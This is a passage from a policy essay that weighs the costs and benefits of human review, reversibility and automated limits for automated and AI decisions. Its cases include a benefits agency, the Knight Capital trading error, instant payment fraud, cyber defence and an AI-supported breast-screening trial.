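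Reversibility requires storage and duplicate systems. Storage is usually cheap. If the agency kept 5 megabytes of logs, inputs and earlier versions for each of the 100,000 files it screens, a year's records would fit on an ordinary laptop. Maintaining a separate copy of the payment system for testing changes costs more, as does paying staff to practise restoring the system. Keeping extra copies of claimants' bank statements also increases the risk of theft.

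Companies often worry most that safeguards will make them less competitive. A bank that takes two days to approve a loan may lose customers to one that takes two minutes. But much of that loss is the other bank's gain, so a regulator should count only what customers lose by waiting and what the country loses if business moves abroad. Requiring the same minimum safeguards of every bank also solves part of the problem, because careful banks no longer have to compete with careless ones at home. This concern matters little for a benefits agency, which has no competitors.

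### What the 70 to 75% figure covers

Human oversight is widely reported to make up 70 to 75% of the variable cost of running a banking agent. The figure appears in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion article by Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB, and in The Tribune's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption*, which covers a later report by the consultancy McKinsey. It appears to come from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, which uses prices from July 2026.

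The figure is for an agent that performs a customer service task in a bank. Tokens, the units of text for which AI companies charge, frequently account for another 20 to 25% of the variable costs. The calculation leaves out fixed costs, such as cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. It also does not apply to every kind of work. McKinsey notes that tasks such as writing code use far more tokens. McKinsey also expects risk and functional experts to review 10 to 20% of an agent's runs in customer onboarding, but that is a different task, so combining the two figures would not give the cost of one review.

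A high share of costs going to oversight does not show that a bank spends too much on it. Suppose a task has variable costs of €10, including €7.25 for oversight and €2.25 for tokens. If the price of tokens halved, oversight's share would rise to about 82%, even though reviewers did the same work for the same pay. Automation can also save money while people remain involved. In McKinsey's illustration of opening a bank account, two to four teams provide oversight, but the total cost per customer falls from $50–$150 to $10–$30.

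McKinsey advises redesigning the work so that fewer cases need a person. In a later report, it also suggests checking a sample of outputs instead of all of them, but cautions that this needs careful thought in regulated banking functions, according to The Tribune. That caution seems justified, because in the weakest of the published evaluations that the report covers, roughly one run in four gave a different answer to the same input. Checking a sample would reveal that the agent was inconsistent, but it would not protect the customers whose cases were not checked.

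### When a review is worth its cost

An institution can compare the costs and benefits of reviewing one proposed action. A review pays if

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × M

where p is the share of proposals that are wrong, d is the catch rate, L is the loss from an error that stands, c is the cost of a review, f is the share of right actions that reviewers block and M is the loss from blocking one. The left side is the average loss that a review prevents. The right side is what it costs, including the harm done by reviewers' own mistakes.

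At the benefits agency, p is 0.1 and L is €1,500. If caseworkers catch 60% of the errors and the other values are as above (c = €15, f = 0.05 and M = €200), the left side is 0.1 × 0.6 × €1,500 = €90 and the right side is €15 + 0.9 × 0.05 × €200 = €24. Each review saves a net €66 on average, or €264,000 a year across 4,000 proposals.

The review would break even at a catch rate of 24 ÷ (0.1 × 1,500), or 16%. The agency could use the tests with planted errors to check whether caseworkers exceed that rate. If they caught 30 of 50, the agency could be confident that review was worth its cost. If they caught only five, the true rate could be above or below 16%, so the agency could not tell.

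Review is less useful when the system is more accurate. If the other figures stay the same, reviewing every proposal costs more than it saves once fewer than about 2.7% of proposals are wrong. The agency could then review only the proposals most likely to be wrong, or those that would do the most damage if wrong.

The formula assumes that a decision can wait at no cost. Where it cannot, the right side needs another term:

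p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × (f × M + D)

where D is the average loss from delaying a right action. The benefits agency's review would still pay as long as D was below about €73, which is less than four days of benefits. If the agency later recovered 80% of the extra payments, the delay could last about 18 days. In some other sectors, a delay of a few minutes is enough to reverse the result.

### How far reversibility can replace approval

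The 14-day notice period lets claimants correct half of the wrong proposals before payments stop, so the average loss per wrong proposal falls from €1,500 to €750. A review then prevents €45 of loss instead of €90, which is still more than the €24 it costs. But reviewers now have to catch 32% of wrong proposals to break even, up from 16%. When errors are easier to undo, reviewers have to catch a larger share of them to justify their cost.

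The table compares the two safeguards over a year, assuming that caseworkers catch 60% of errors and the agency recovers 80% of the extra payments it makes during the notice period. It excludes the cost of sending the notices.

| Safeguard | Loss left with claimants | Cost of the safeguard | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €600,000 | €0 | €0 |
| Review | €240,000 | €96,000 | €264,000 |
| Notice | €300,000 | €201,600 | €98,400 |
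| Review and notice | €120,000 | €297,600 | €182,400 |

Review alone has the largest net gain. But if caseworkers caught only 10% of the errors, review alone would lose €36,000 a year, while notice alone would still gain €98,400. Reversibility can therefore partly replace prior approval, and is especially valuable when an agency's reviewers are weak or untested. Such an agency has good reason to introduce the notice period first and test its caseworkers before relying on them.

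Using both safeguards leaves claimants with the smallest loss but does not produce the largest net gain. Compared with review alone, adding the notice period saves claimants €120,000 and costs the agency €201,600. Using both is the better choice if losing a euro is more than 1.68 times as bad for a claimant as for the agency. That seems plausible for someone who cannot pay her rent, but it is a moral and political judgement.

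### What the calculation leaves out

The formula assigns the same average harm to every wrong suspension. If caseworkers catch mostly simple errors that cost claimants €200 and miss the ones that lead to evictions, their catch rate will overstate the harm they prevent. The comparison also assumes that notice and review catch errors independently. But both may catch the obvious mistakes, such as a duplicate payslip, and miss the same difficult ones, in which case having both is worth less than the table shows.

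This comparison also leaves out some benefits of human review. A caseworker who finds three similar errors in a week can report the fault before it affects hundreds of people. But review can also make managers complacent about a bad system, which was Green's main objection to oversight policies.

The calculation also covers only one proposal at a time, although a single fault can affect thousands. An institution should therefore repeat it for the largest group of actions that could fail together. It does not account for rights either, and a claimant may be entitled to a hearing even if the hearing costs more than her benefits are worth.

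### Securities trading

On 1 August 2012, a software fault at the American trading firm Knight Capital led to losses of more than $460 million after 45 minutes of trading. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and an old function on that server kept sending orders because it could no longer detect when customers' orders had been filled. The SEC, the American securities regulator, found that the firm sent more than 4 million orders. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails referring to an error, but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them.

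By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own, according to the SEC order quoted by Courthouse News. The losses nearly bankrupted the firm (Los Angeles Times, *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine*, 2013).

Requiring a person to approve each order in advance could not have worked here. At ten seconds per order, one person would have needed about 11,000 hours, or nearly seven working years, to approve 4 million orders. Monitoring by people was not enough either. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that Knight kept sending orders while its staff looked for the fault, because its risk-monitoring tool could not stop the orders automatically. In one attempted repair, staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers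 where it was working.

Trading rules replace approval of each order with limits that a computer enforces before the order reaches the market. Better Regulation's *Article 15 Pre-trade controls on order entry* requires firms in the EU to use price collars, which block orders outside a set price range, and to cap the value and volume of each order. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) adds real-time alerts and checks after trades. Exchanges and other trading venues must limit how many orders each member can send per second, according to Better Regulation.

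Under Article 12 of the same regulation, in the chapter *Resilience of trading systems*, firms must also have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. *Kill functionality* (2017), from the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, describes this as essential. But a kill switch doesn't undo trades that have already gone through. If Knight had pressed one after 20 minutes, it would still have held all the shares it had bought by then. A limit on the firm's total exposure is more useful because it can take effect before the unwanted position becomes ruinous.

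A limit protects a firm only if it is connected to the system and set at a sensible level. The American Market Access Rule, in effect since 2011, already required brokers to have controls against erroneous orders and orders above pre-set capital thresholds, as WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* notes. Knight had thresholds but had not linked them to an automatic stop. Lofchie's *SEC Settles Charges with Firm for Market Access Rule Violations* describes a later case in which another firm set its limits "so high that it rendered them ineffective". The SEC alleged that this firm disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014. Regulators should therefore ask firms to show that a limit would have stopped past accidents and to have someone trigger it in a test.

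### Instant payments

EU law requires banks to complete instant transfers in euros within ten seconds, at any hour, which leaves very little time to check each payment. Fast payment at any hour helps a small business that needs to pay its staff on a Saturday, but it also lets a fraudster move stolen money through several accounts while the victim is still on the phone.

The usual form of prior approval fails against many of these frauds because the victim is the one who approves the payment. Someone who believes she is talking to her bank will confirm the amount, enter her password and press "send". Asking her to confirm again may only make her approve more quickly.

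Suppose one payment in 2,000 is fraudulent, the average fraud costs €2,000, and a call from bank staff would cost €10 and stop 70% of frauds. Calling about every payment would prevent an average loss of only €0.70 per call. If software could pick out a group of payments of which one in five was fraudulent, each call would prevent an average loss of €280. Holding those payments would be worthwhile unless the delay cost each honest customer more than about €340. These figures are invented, but they show why banks need the power to hold selected payments more than they need staff to approve every payment. Frauds the software missed would still go through.

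Since October 2024, British law has allowed payment firms to delay a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and need time to investigate. They must tell the customer about the delay and are liable for any interest and charges that result from it. That liability discourages firms from holding payments carelessly, although it would do little to compensate a family whose house purchase fell through.

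Banks in the euro area must also check whether the recipient's name matches the account before a transfer goes ahead. The check takes seconds and does not itself block the transfer, but it gives the customer information that did not come from the fraudster.

Customers seem to want limits on AI agents. In *Banks seek to rein in soaring AI agent costs, McKinsey says*, Bautzer reports on a McKinsey survey of 46,000 bank customers. Of those who used AI, 72% would let a bank's agent carry out one financial task, but they would cap what it could approve by itself at $500. Most banks currently block outside agents from authorising any transactions. A cap would be more convenient for customers than a block and would keep any single loss bearable, but it would also have to cover the daily total, because an agent could otherwise make 40 payments of $499.

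### Cyber defence

An intruder who gets into one office computer may reach many others before an analyst reads the first alert. Security software can disconnect the suspicious computer from the network. A false alarm is inconvenient, but staff can usually reconnect the computer within minutes.

Suppose four in five intruder alarms are false and an analyst would recognise 90% of the false ones. Disconnecting an ordinary laptop by mistake costs €25 in lost work, so asking the analyst first would save an average of 0.8 × 0.9 × €25 = €18 per alarm. But if a real intruder reached 63 more computers during the half hour the analyst needed, and each cost €500, the delay would cost €31,500. Since one alarm in five is real, that averages €6,300 per alarm, plus perhaps €10 for the analyst's time. The software should therefore disconnect the laptop immediately.

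The answer changes for a machine that controls a patient's treatment. With the same probabilities, asking a person first is worthwhile if a mistaken disconnection would cost more than about €8,800, and the harm to a patient could be far greater. A hospital should therefore decide beforehand which machines the software may disconnect by itself and which need a person's approval. Staff should review each disconnection soon afterwards, so that a false alarm doesn't leave someone without a computer all day.

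An AI system that is allowed to act quickly on one machine should not automatically be allowed to act on every machine at once. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update and withdrew it after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, many of which staff had to repair by hand. An AI system that could change defences everywhere would pose the same danger, although AI did not decide to send this update. Sending changes to a small group of computers first is slower, but it gives staff a chance to notice a fault before it spreads. The delay is nearly always worthwhile for a routine update, but it may not be for an emergency block on a known attack.

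### Breast screening

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram, but breast radiologists are in short supply, according to Lund University. If a clinic has too few, women wait longer for results and possibly for treatment. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could reduce radiologists' workload without missing more cancers.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which a computer randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images. When the software failed to analyse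 an examination, which happened 342 times, the woman received standard care.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers detected | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |

The number of readings fell by 44%, while radiologists found 76 more cancers and recalled only seven more women who turned out not to have cancer. This is much better evidence than testing an AI system on old images, because it measures what happened to women in a screening programme.

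Finding more cancers at screening would be less impressive if many others appeared before the next appointment. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, found 1.55 of these interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The ratio was 0.88, with a plausible range from 0.65 to 1.18. The whole range fell below 1.2, the limit the researchers had set beforehand, so they could conclude that screening with AI was not substantially worse, but not that it reduced interval cancers. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or the treatment of cancers that would never have caused harm.

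The AI score replaced the second reader for most women, but a radiologist still decided every case. Gommers said that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI", according to ScienceBlog. Radiologists could see the risk score from the start, but they were instructed to read the images before turning on the AI's marks, which may have limited automation bias. A hospital that showed the marks immediately, or used less experienced readers, might get worse results.

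The trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show how many of the additional cancers were found because of the marks and how many because double reading was concentrated on the riskiest images. It also used one AI product and one type of mammography machine in one part of Sweden. Another country should therefore measure detection and interval cancers itself before it stops using a second reader.

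### Three positions on efficiency

People disagree about how much cost and speed should matter. Some think anyone affected by a serious decision has a right to a human decision-maker, whatever that costs. Others want oversight to be proportional to the risk. A third group would mostly replace human approval with limits set in advance and continuous monitoring.

Supporters of a right to a human decision argue that anyone with power over another person's life should have to listen to her and be able to respond to circumstances that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. On this view, efficiency is the wrong test. Suppose the benefits agency's error rate fell to 1%. Reviewing every proposal would cost about €99,600 a year and prevent 24 wrongful suspensions, or €4,150 for each loss of €1,500 prevented. Under the formula, the agency should end the reviews and compensate the 40 people who were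 wronged. But compensation would not return a lost home, and none of the 40 agreed to bear that risk so that the agency could save money.

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq considered several justifications for such a right, including accuracy and people's interest in taking part, and concluded that none supports it in general. He preferred a right to a well-calibrated machine decision that people can enforce in court. Tests on reviewers support part of his argument, because a claimant gains little from a caseworker who approves whatever the system proposes. They are a weaker objection to a right to be heard. If one claimant in ten asked for a human decision, the agency would spend only €6,000 a year on reviews at €15 each. It should offer reviews in every notice and help people who are too ill or frightened to ask.

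This right fits decisions about a particular person's income, job or liberty. It makes little sense for Knight's 4 million orders, or for stopping suspicious bank payments, where waiting for an analyst would leave a customer's account open to thieves. An innocent customer does need to be able to reach a person soon after the bank has held her payment. The MASAI trial is not evidence against the right, because a human still made the decision for every woman, but it does suggest that a right to two human readers would have been a mistake.

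Supporters of limits and monitoring argue that people can no longer follow what the most complex agents do. An opinion article on Mondaq argues that a human in the loop can no longer be assumed to ensure safety when such agents take actions with serious consequences. It proposes that machines monitor the agents and alert people, who can then intervene. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) similarly argues that the EU AI Act's oversight duties are poorly suited to systems meant to operate largely without people. The Mondaq article concedes that the monitoring technology will not be good enough for at least a year, and advises most companies to start with simpler agents. These points support delaying some uses of agents as much as they support dropping human approval.

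Knight's losses are strong evidence for limits, but limits mainly catch unusual behaviour. The benefits agency's daily cap would limit the harm from a faulty update, but it would not stop the one or two wrong suspensions on a normal day, which would add up to the same total of 400 people over a year. Limits therefore cannot replace review of individual cases unless the loss from each error is small or someone can quickly repair it.

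Oversight proportionate to risk fits the widest range of cases. Pan, in The Business Times, suggests considering the effect on the customer, the value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty, and says a bank should be able to explain which risk each human checkpoint controls. His employer sells technology to companies that build AI systems, but the same reasoning supports the Swedish trial's second reader for high-risk images and a hospital's refusal to let software disconnect a ventilator. It is also consistent with Anthropic's advice against requiring human approval for every action.

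Its main weakness is that the institution usually does the weighing. The benefits agency would spend €96,000 a year on review and its costs, but claimants would receive almost all of the benefit. If the agency counted only its own losses, L would be close to zero and no review would appear worth its cost. A regulator should therefore set a minimum value for L that reflects what claimants lose, require the agency to measure p and d, and publish the calculation so that claimants' representatives can challenge it.
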